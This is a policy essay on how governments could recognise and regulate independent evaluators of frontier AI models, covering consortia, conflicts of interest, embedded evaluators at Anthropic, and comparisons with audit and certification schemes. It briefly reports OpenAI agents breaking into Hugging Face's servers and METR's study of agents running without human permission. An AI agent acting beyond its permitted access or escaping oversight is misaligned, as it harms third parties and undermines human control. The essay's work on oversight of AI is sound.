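Governments also select consortia to build models. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open-source frontier model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). South Korea has gone further by making consortia compete over several rounds.

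The South Korean project began in June 2025 and aims for a domestic model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The science ministry chose five teams, eliminated those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and later added one led by the start-up Motif Technologies. Naver's team had performed well enough to continue but failed a requirement that the model be original, because the team had used part of a Chinese model.

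In August the ministry cut the four remaining teams to three, using benchmark results combined with scores from experts and users. The Korean news site iNews24 published the breakdown in an article by 안 (2026), *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
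| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif was eliminated and filed an objection. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, while its rivals scored between 31 and 37. Motif wanted to see the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but the ministry defended its weighting. Only three teams were in the next stage in October, so the objection apparently failed.

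The published figures show how a benchmark leader could lose. User scores carried the fewest points but differed the most between teams. The top team on benchmarks gained at most 4 points over the last-placed team in that part, but could fall 7.4 points behind the leaders by coming last with both experts and users. The ministry's benchmark score also differs from the public index, so Motif's benchmark lead may have been smaller than the index suggests.

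A competition like this suits developers because the ministry can test the finished model without knowing which member did what. An evaluation team doesn't produce a model that can be tested this way, so the closest substitute is a trial in which several teams test the same model. If officials scored the trial by adding up points, with 25 for each of the four skills in the pathogen example and a pass mark of 70, a team with no points for biology and full marks for the rest would pass with 75, even though nobody on it understood the hazard. Each essential skill therefore needs its own minimum score, much as the originality requirement worked in Korea.

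Rounds of elimination also take time, and a government's plans can change before they finish. In September 2026 the Korean ministry was reconsidering the final evaluation. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that by October the ministry had decided to continue, with two finalists expected in February. But it was also preparing a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won of government investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) puts that investment at about $3.5 billion. Evaluators who had hired staff for a long competition would face the same uncertainty, usually with much less money than LG or SK Telecom.

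### Who signs the result, and who pays for mistakes?

A government that recognises joint teams needs rules for who is responsible for a joint report's conclusion. The most workable arrangement is probably for each specialist to sign its own part and for the lead to sign the whole, confirming that the conclusion follows from the parts. A member that disagrees should be able to attach its reasons. Otherwise a biologist who thought the test was too easy might have to choose between staying silent and leaving the team.

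Liability is harder to divide fairly. Joint and several liability protects the government from having to prove which member caused a loss. But suppose the biology laboratory earns €200,000 from a €2 million contract and another member's leak causes €5 million of damage. The laboratory could have to pay the full amount and then try to recover it from its partners. Many universities would refuse those terms, and the government would lose the people who understand the hazard.

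Making the lead liable for everything would protect small members, but few nonprofits could afford to lead. A compromise would limit each member's liability for ordinary mistakes to a multiple of its fee, require the lead to insure the rest, and remove the limit for anyone who deliberately leaks the model. The government would still bear some of the risk, because insurers may not cover the largest losses.

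### Who may see the model?

The more organisations that handle an unreleased model, the more ways it could leak. NIST's rule that every participant must be named in an agreement would be a good start for a joint team too, but the team would also need limits on what each person can see. The statisticians could work with scores and coded task labels, without reading answers about pathogens. The biologists need to read those answers, but they don't need access to the model's weights.

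The lead can't be shut out in this way, because it must be able to check the conclusion it signs. If part of the test is classified, at least one person at the lead needs the right security clearance. The developer should also know in advance which organisations will handle its model, and have a chance to object with reasons, as it can under the EU's Article 92 procedure.

### What happens when a member leaves?

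Joint teams are fragile because each member may have a skill that nobody else on the team has. If each of the four members independently has a 90% chance of staying for the whole contract, the chance that all four stay is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The team therefore has about a one in three chance of losing a skill it can't do without. To have a 90% chance of keeping everyone, the team would need each member to be about 97.4% likely to stay.

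A reserve makes the team much more likely to keep all four skills. Suppose a fifth organisation could take over any one of the four roles and was also 90% likely to be available. There would then be about a 92% chance that either nobody left, or one member left and the reserve stepped in. It would be hard to find one organisation that could replace either a virologist or a secure data centre, so a team might need a separate reserve for each of its scarcest skills.

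The members' decisions to stay or leave may not be independent. If they would all leave for the same reason, such as a cut in the project's funding, the chance of keeping the whole team is closer to 90%, but a reserve member is less useful because it would probably leave too. A single company can also lose its only biologist, but it can usually hire another without outside approval, whereas a new consortium member needs a contract, access to secrets and the government's approval.

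The rule should require members to give notice before they leave a consortium, and it should suspend the part of the consortium's recognition that depended on the missing skill. If the biologists left halfway through an evaluation, the others could keep the computers running and preserve the records, but they shouldn't publish a finding on pathogens until the government had approved a replacement. Recognition should belong to the consortium, not to its members. After a consortium broke up, each organisation could cite the work it had done itself, as in *Esaprojekt*, but couldn't present itself as a recognised evaluator.

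### May a developer belong?

Developers do little harm in a membership consortium, and NIST needs what they know about testing. In a joint team, the developer of the model under test can supply access and technical help, but it can't be a member. If it were, it would share responsibility for judging its own product, and the team would no longer be an outside evaluator.

A rival developer is harder to include. It may have the best elicitation skills, but membership could show it a competitor's unreleased model, and it might gain if that model did badly. One solution is to let the rival contribute tools and train the team on public models, but exclude it from the test. The team would get much of the benefit of the rival's skills, but would not have its engineers' help when something unexpected happened.

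Under H.R. 9363, a consortium might qualify because one member had built a frontier model, even if no member had ever evaluated one. A rule for consortia should count a developer's experience only for the task that the developer will perform.

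## How independent must a capable evaluator be?

Keeping a developer off the team that judges its own model doesn't make the rest of the team independent. The people with the most experience testing frontier models work for developers or used to. Most of the others depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and often for money or free computing power.

These ties can affect a test without anyone lying. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. An evaluator that wants to please a developer can stop improving its prompts a week early, and its logs would look like those of an honest team that ran out of time.

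The draft Great American AI Act requires an applicant for a licence as an independent verification organisation (IVO) to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, but a frontier developer can be a covered entity without any test of independence. The difference makes sense in the draft because covered status mainly protects information that an organisation gives to CAISI. The lack of a test is harder to defend in H.R. 9363, under which a developer could get an agreement to test a competitor's model without showing that it was independent.

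The IVO standard has the opposite problem, because no IVO could be literally independent of the industry when its clients would be AI developers. The director of CAISI would have to decide which ties matter.

### Six ties and their remedies

| Tie to the developer | What could go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The evaluator loses money if it reports a danger | A ban, covering the organisation and everyone on the project |
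| Fees | The evaluator softens its findings to win the next contract | A ban on fees that depend on the findings; pooled funding or assignment by government for the rest |
| Free access or credits | The developer withdraws them after an unwelcome report | Disclosure of their value; public or pooled money for credits; a legal right to access |
| Former staff | Testers go easy on old colleagues or hope to return | Disclosure, a waiting period and rotation |
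| Having designed the safeguard under test | The evaluator marks its own work | A ban on testing that safeguard for a set period |
| Control over publication | The public sees only the flattering findings | A ban on vetoes; disclosure of important redactions |

Ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to deal with, because banning evaluators from owning shares in the developers they evaluate would exclude few of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already sets the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Testers who used to work for a private developer may still own shares that are hard to sell, and they should not work on evaluations of that developer until they no longer own the shares.

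Fees are a harder problem, because somebody has to pay the evaluator. The international code of ethics for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened if one listed client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years running, and normally makes the firm give up the audit if this continues for five years. If ten developers each hired one IVO and all paid the same, an IVO with no other income would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, so only one IVO could comply. The accountants' limit works because thousands of companies need auditors. In a market as small as frontier AI, it makes more sense to collect the fees in a common fund and have a public body assign the work, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes for its clearinghouse.

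Free tokens are a less obvious form of payment. METR, the evaluation non-profit, accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. An evaluator that used 100 billion tokens a year, at an assumed $5 per million, would receive the equivalent of $500,000 a year. A government or foundation could pay that bill, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so the remedy for dependence on access has to be a legal right like the one in the IVO proposal.

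Staff move between developers and evaluators in both directions. American law bars a bank's senior federal examiner from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving the government, and a similar rule would suit evaluators. For people coming from a developer, the breadth of the rule greatly affects how many can work as evaluators. Suppose 100 people can lead a certain kind of test. Sixty work for developers, and 25 of the other 40 left one within the past two years. A two-year ban on anyone from the industry would leave 15 people. If the ban covered only models from a person's former employer, and the 25 came in equal numbers from five developers, 35 people could test any one developer's model.

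An organisation that designed a safeguard should not test it. Desai, the audit executive who criticised the White House accord's lack of standards for assessors, warns that a firm that tests its own safeguard deserves scrutiny even if its report is favourable. ISO's rules for bodies that certify management systems generally require them to wait at least two years before certifying a system they have advised on.

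The IVO proposal comes close to breaking this principle, because an IVO would both prescribe fixes and check them. An IVO that designs a fix in January and audits it in July has a reason to find that the fix works. It could avoid this conflict by specifying what a fix must achieve and leaving the design to the developer.

METR has a weaker tie of the same kind. It developed an early approach in which companies strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on that approach. METR now reviews some of those companies' risk reports. This doesn't disqualify METR, since it didn't write the particular safeguards, but an evaluator without that history might notice a flaw in the whole approach sooner.

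### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella also called for embedded evaluators that month.

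More than 100 people responded with an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the idea and set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs it or has other significant business with it, and none of its pay depends on its findings.
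2. **Variety.** Companies embed several organisations with deep expertise in different risks, and let them reveal where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
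4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reports something unflattering does not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk to staff candidly and one-on-one.

The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the heads of FAR.AI and SaferAI, and staff of METR and SecureBio. These four organisations could gain work if companies embedded more evaluators, although most of the first condition would restrict the same organisations.

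The letter cites a standard called AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms, and METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Anthropic is working with both, and with the consultancy Accenture, which has been its commercial partner since 2025 and helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. On a strict reading, Accenture fails the first condition because it has other significant business with Anthropic. Anthropic has a reason to want Accenture, which probably knows more than METR about checking a large company's procedures, but readers of Accenture's findings should know about the partnership.

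### What financial auditors do differently

The rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States resemble the letter's first condition but are more detailed. An auditor can't own shares in a client, accept a fee that depends on the result, keep the client's accounts or design its financial systems. It may sell the client some other services, such as tax advice, if the board's audit committee approves. The letter is stricter here because it rules out any significant outside business.

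Auditing also has three safeguards that the letter lacks. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A public oversight board inspects auditors' work. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce it, disclose recent disagreements, and file a written statement from the auditor confirming or disputing the company's account.

Rotation would suit embedded evaluators, because people who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to think like them. But newcomers need time to learn the company's systems. A team of six that replaced one member every six months would turn over completely in three years and always have experienced people on it.

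However, the signatories want more openness than auditors provide. The public sees an auditor's opinion but not the working papers behind it. This is tolerable in auditing because the oversight board's inspectors can read those papers, but nobody has that role for frontier AI.

The independent quality review that Desai recommends would partly fill this gap. Desai also points to a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Frontier evaluations could divide the work similarly, with a firm bound by strict independence rules overseeing technical specialists who have closer ties to the industry.

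### METR's work at Anthropic

METR has been unusually frank about how its dependence on developers affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies could redact confidential information but had no right to approve the public report, though any company could have silently withdrawn before approving the release of its own information. METR wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced this arrangement and some later decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

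METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices shows that they were wrong. The most worrying choice was to let companies withdraw without announcing it. If the company with the worst results had done so, METR would have reported on the other three, and the public might never have learned that a fourth took part. Applying the auditors' rule on dismissals would prevent this, because a company would have to announce its withdrawal.

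METR's agreements with Anthropic have become less restrictive. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of part of its August report, but it didn't, and it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). On 15 October, it announced new access for METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

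The first large result came on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

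METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's benchmark index, METR estimated a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

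Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

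Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. The open letter would also allow redactions to protect critical intellectual property, so a company could meet all five conditions and still hide much of the same evidence. But withholding this evidence leaves readers unable to check the central judgement. They can question the choice of benchmark, for instance, but can't assess most of the internal evidence that METR found persuasive.

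Access to inside information changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had "not yet" doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite confidential version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although the numbers barely differ, "not yet" would have reassured readers more than the private text justified.

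METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

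Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' rules would probably force METR to withdraw because of such ties. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

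The point about authority is right, and the October terms did not change it, because Anthropic offered them voluntarily. The published criticisms are good evidence against the stronger claim that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear, but weaker evidence about what METR would do if a finding were likely to end its access. Moving the project team to a separate office and having someone without social ties to Anthropic review its report could reduce the influence of those ties fairly cheaply.

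An evaluator that is independent of developers may still not be neutral. METR's mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and donors who share that concern pay for much of its work. A sceptic could suspect METR of being too quick to see danger, and would need to see the evidence behind its findings to judge whether it is.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

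The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company defended its decision on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak wrote that the reason given for the dismissal was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

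According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information changed hands, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee who is allowed to talk to an evaluator can still send it protected information, but a company can also use a loosely written rule to punish someone for being too candid. The researchers feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

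The open letter from September calls for candid conversations between evaluators and staff, but the protection against retaliation it proposes covers only evaluators. A company could protect its staff too by agreeing written rules with the evaluator, before the work starts, on what staff may share and through which channel. Staff who followed the rules would be safe from discipline, and if the company accused someone of breaking them, the evaluator could give its own account to the board.

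### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

A director who read "independence from the AI industry" literally might have to refuse METR a licence. METR turns down developers' money, but it uses their free tokens, depends on them for access and has staff with friends in the industry. The applicants that passed could be firms with no ties to AI companies because they had never worked on frontier models. If such a firm tested a dangerous model badly and found nothing, its independence would make people more likely to believe the wrong result.

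Lack of independence is as serious a risk as lack of skill. A developer's own team may be the best in the world at elicitation, but when it reports that a model is safe, outsiders can't tell whether it searched thoroughly or only as far as suited the developer. A similar problem arises when a skilled outside evaluator needs the developer's next contract. Its report of danger is believable because it had reasons not to make one, but a report that the model is safe, which the developer wants to publish, is much weaker evidence.

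Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" a company's claims in the usual sense. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that the field can develop standards instead of relying on private judgement. Readers who can see the prompts, transcripts and reasoning don't have to trust the evaluator as much, which makes it safer to use skilled people who have some ties to the industry.

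Where secrecy is justified, a second reader can do much of the same job. CAISI or another evaluator could read the full version of a redacted assessment like METR's under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. The second reader would need enough skill to follow the work, but far less time than the original team. It should not depend on the same developer. If a test of dangerous capabilities found nothing, the reader could also rerun part of it with a larger budget to see whether the first team had stopped too soon.

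Governments could also ban evaluators from owning shares in the developer, accepting fees that depend on the findings, testing their own safeguards, or letting the developer veto publication. These bans would exclude few competent people, because almost anyone can comply by selling shares, changing a contract or leaving one task to a colleague. Disclosure and waiting periods are enough for most personal ties. But evaluators also depend on developers for access, and they can't fix that alone. Until a law guarantees access, a developer should at least have to announce when it ends an evaluation early and let the evaluator respond.

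## Does admitting more organisations lower the standard of evaluation?

A government that bans the worst conflicts of interest must still decide how many evaluators to admit. No screen for competence is perfect, so loosening it to admit more good evaluators will usually admit more bad ones too. The harm these do depends largely on who picks the evaluator for each job and whether anyone repeats the work.

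### The case for a wide gate

An expert group that advised California in 2025 wanted large-scale outside evaluation. In its report, quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the group pointed to the "thousands of individuals" willing to evaluate risks, many more than work in developers' own or contracted teams, and to the "unmatched diversity" of outside evaluators. Far more people are willing to test a model than are able to, but a small group can't easily match that diversity. A government that recognises only five evaluators is unlikely to have both one that can test safeguards in Telugu and one that knows how nerve agents are made.

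The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outsiders who choose their own methods can check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up under a different kind of test, and can add to the developer's testing capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for an ecosystem of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on governments for all the expertise and capacity.

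The market for outside evaluation is currently small. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and a few funders paid for much of their work. If a few firms do nearly all the outside testing, a flaw in one firm's method can affect several developers' models. Officials would also find it hard to withdraw recognition from a firm that half the industry uses.

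### The case for a narrow gate

Hardly anyone argues openly for having as few evaluators as possible. The case for it comes mostly from people describing shortages. When California legislators considered mandatory AI audits, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis called auditing a "nascent industry" that needed time to grow before it could meet demand.

Access is scarce too. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators often share a single, capped connection to a model, and some get only days to test it. Suppose ten teams evenly split an allowance of 10 billion tokens before a model's release. Each could make ten attempts at a task like the UK institute's simulated network attack, which allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. With 20 teams, each could make only five. Unless developers provide more access, admitting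 more evaluators could produce more tests that are too shallow to find anything.

Money can also be spread too thinly across many evaluators. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cyber benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty such tasks would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. Ten small evaluators could not each afford their own set, but they could perhaps share one.

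Leaks are another reason for caution. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists on the risks of outside access. Even if every organisation is careful, the chance of a leak grows as more of them hold an unreleased model, as long as their risks are mostly separate. For example, if each had a 1% chance of leaking the model in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five organisations and 39% with 50.

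A developer with many evaluators to choose from can choose a lenient one. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers more reason to do so. According to the draft summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued over harm caused by a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Legislators later dropped that provision.

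### Working through the trade-off

Suppose 100 organisations apply and 30 are competent. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how well any screening process identifies competent AI evaluators.

| | Strict screen | Loose screen |
|---|---|---|
| Competent applicants admitted | 24 of 30 (80%) | 28.5 of 30 (95%) |
| Other applicants admitted | 7 of 70 (10%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Total admitted | 31 | About 57 |
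| Share of those admitted who are competent | 77% | 50% |

Switching to the loose screen adds 4.5 competent evaluators and 21 incompetent ones, so it would be worth doing only if an extra competent evaluator did almost five times as much good as an extra incompetent one did harm.

The result also depends on who applies. If 60 of the 100 applicants were competent, the strict list would be 92% competent and the loose one 78%. If only ten were, the shares would fall to 47% and 21%. A licence that brings in a lot of business will probably attract more weak applicants, so the same rules could produce a good list in the first year and a much worse one in the third.

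Suppose ten developers each have two audits a year, and each audit takes 60 person-weeks. That makes 1,200 person-weeks of work a year. If each specialist spends 40 weeks a year on audits and the rest on holidays, training and gaps between jobs, the whole system needs about 30 full-time specialists. The 60-week figure is a guess, but a reasonable one, given that METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks and covered one question.

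The 24 competent organisations on the strict list could probably find 30 specialists between them. A shortage is more likely at busy times or in one field. If half the year's audits fell in the same ten weeks, the organisations would need 60 people at once. If a quarter of the work were in biology, they would need seven or eight full-time biologists with experience of testing models, who may be harder to find than all the other specialists. On these figures, a government would do better to recruit in the scarce fields than to lower the standard for everyone.

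The averages in the table matter only if developers pick evaluators more or less at random. If they do, the chance of getting an incompetent evaluator is 23% on the strict list and 50% on the loose one. But a developer that wants an incompetent evaluator, and can recognise one, will find seven on the strict list. A stricter screen therefore does little to stop developers from seeking out incompetent evaluators unless it excludes nearly all of them, and taking the choice away from developers would do more.

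### Four schemes with a record

Other industries have already faced this choice. Private assessors check companies' security under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, and under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers American defence contractors. EU notified bodies certify many medical devices, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay.

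| Scheme | Entry test | Recognised bodies | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Accreditation, after at least a year in a general inspection programme | 9 in 2012; later 42 | Final authorisation of a service took one to two years by late 2024 |
| CMMC | A government check of the assessor's own cybersecurity; qualified staff | 1 in mid-2021; about 80 in late 2025 | Six years from announcement to the first contracts that required it |
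| Notified bodies | Designation by a national authority, now after a joint inspection with EU experts | About 80 in 2012; 20 in May 2021; about 50 in late 2024 | Certificates often took more than a year; the EU extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 |
| Rating agencies | Informal recognition until the 2006 reform; now a three-year record and statements from ten investors | 3 in 1975; 3 in 2000; about 10 since 2008 | Some early applicants waited years; the SEC now has 90 days to register an applicant or start proceedings to refuse |

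#### FedRAMP

FedRAMP started with nine recognised assessors in 2012 (*GSA taps 9 as FedRAMP third-party assessment organizations*, Washington Technology, 2012). An undated blog post by Ignyte, which sells compliance software, puts the later number at 42. Despite this growth, nearly 90 services were waiting for authorisation at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year (FedRAMP, 2025). The services were waiting for the government's own final review, so recognising more assessors would probably have made the queue longer.

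FedRAMP cleared the backlog by moving nearly all its staff onto it and narrowing the review. Reviewers now check that agencies have the information to judge the risk themselves, instead of trying to remove all risk. The programme completed 131 authorisations under its older process that year and cut final review to under 30 days. But a narrower final review relies more on the assessors, whom the cloud companies hire and pay.

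ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, showed how that can go wrong in its investigation of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos still recommended the product. It stands by that assessment, denies that it would approve something it could not fully vet, and disagreed with FedRAMP's decision to put it on a corrective plan. Microsoft maintains that it was responsive throughout. FedRAMP authorised GCC High in December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it, even though FedRAMP's own reviewers lacked confidence in the product's security.

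Both assessors had passed the entry test, and a harder test would not have got them the missing documents. Evaluators of unreleased models could easily end up in the same position.

A long list of assessors can also make a scheme look bigger than it is. FedRAMP (2026) explained in February that some firms had sought recognition without intending to assess anyone, and that a few had paid for accreditation only to help them sell advice. Assessors must now complete at least two assessments every two years to stay recognised. Even a scheme with dozens of assessors can depend heavily on one. *Schellman first to assess 200 FedRAMP cloud services* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a single firm had assessed 200 services, and FedRAMP listed 557 certified services in mid-2026.

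#### CMMC

CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, created demand for assessments before there were enough assessors to meet it. The Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need a certificate from an outside assessor, renewed every three years, which is about 25,500 assessments a year if spread evenly. With 80 assessors, each would have to complete about 320 a year, or more than one every working day. The Pentagon is phasing in the requirement, partly to give the assessment market time to grow.

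The scheme requires an assessor to pass a government inspection of its own security before it inspects anyone else's, a rule worth copying. But entry rules have to be enforced, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2025 that officials had no adequate check that every assessor met the requirements before authorisation. The scheme is too new to have a long record of good or bad assessments.

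#### Notified bodies

Europe has tightened its rules on who may evaluate medical devices. Under the old rules, each country designated its own evaluators, called notified bodies. Some countries were stricter than others, and a manufacturer could use a notified body from any of them. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on a design that had already failed, and found notified bodies that seemed willing to approve it.

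The best-known failure of that period had a different cause. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the large and experienced notified body that had certified its quality system. The inspectors announced most of their visits in advance, which gave the company time to prepare. Hundreds of thousands of women received the company's implants, and years of litigation followed over what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed.

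The EU passed a stricter law in 2017, with joint inspections of notified bodies and unannounced visits to manufacturers. Only 20 notified bodies had qualified when the law took effect in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Fearing shortages of devices, the EU gave manufacturers several more years to switch. The strict requirements for notified bodies therefore prolonged hospitals' use of devices certified under the old, looser rules. A government that licensed too few AI evaluators could likewise have to keep waiving its own audit rule.

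#### Rating agencies

Limiting recognition to a few credit rating agencies did not keep standards high. For about 30 years, the SEC's main test for recognising an agency was whether the market already used its ratings widely. A newcomer could hardly gain wide use without recognition, and H.R. 9363 could create much the same problem for new evaluators. Mergers brought the number of agencies back to three by 2000. All three rated Enron a safe investment until days before its bankruptcy in 2001, and they later gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

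Competition among credit rating agencies didn't reliably improve their ratings. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch took market share from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults. All three agencies were competing for fees from the companies they rated. But Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover that company.

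These studies cover one industry and only two cases, so they can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a newcomer's effect on quality depends on whose approval it needs to win business. Even a competent evaluator might lower standards if developers choose and pay it, and might raise them if it works for a government or an insurer.

### Where the comparisons break down

Evaluators of frontier AI have very few potential clients. If ten developers each had two audits a year, there would be 40 audits in two years. If every evaluator had to complete two in that time to keep its recognition, as FedRAMP requires, at most 20 organisations could stay recognised. Four of the 24 competent evaluators on the strict list would lose recognition, and more would if the work went mainly to a few large firms. An AI scheme would need to count other evidence of practice, such as supervised tests of open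 models.

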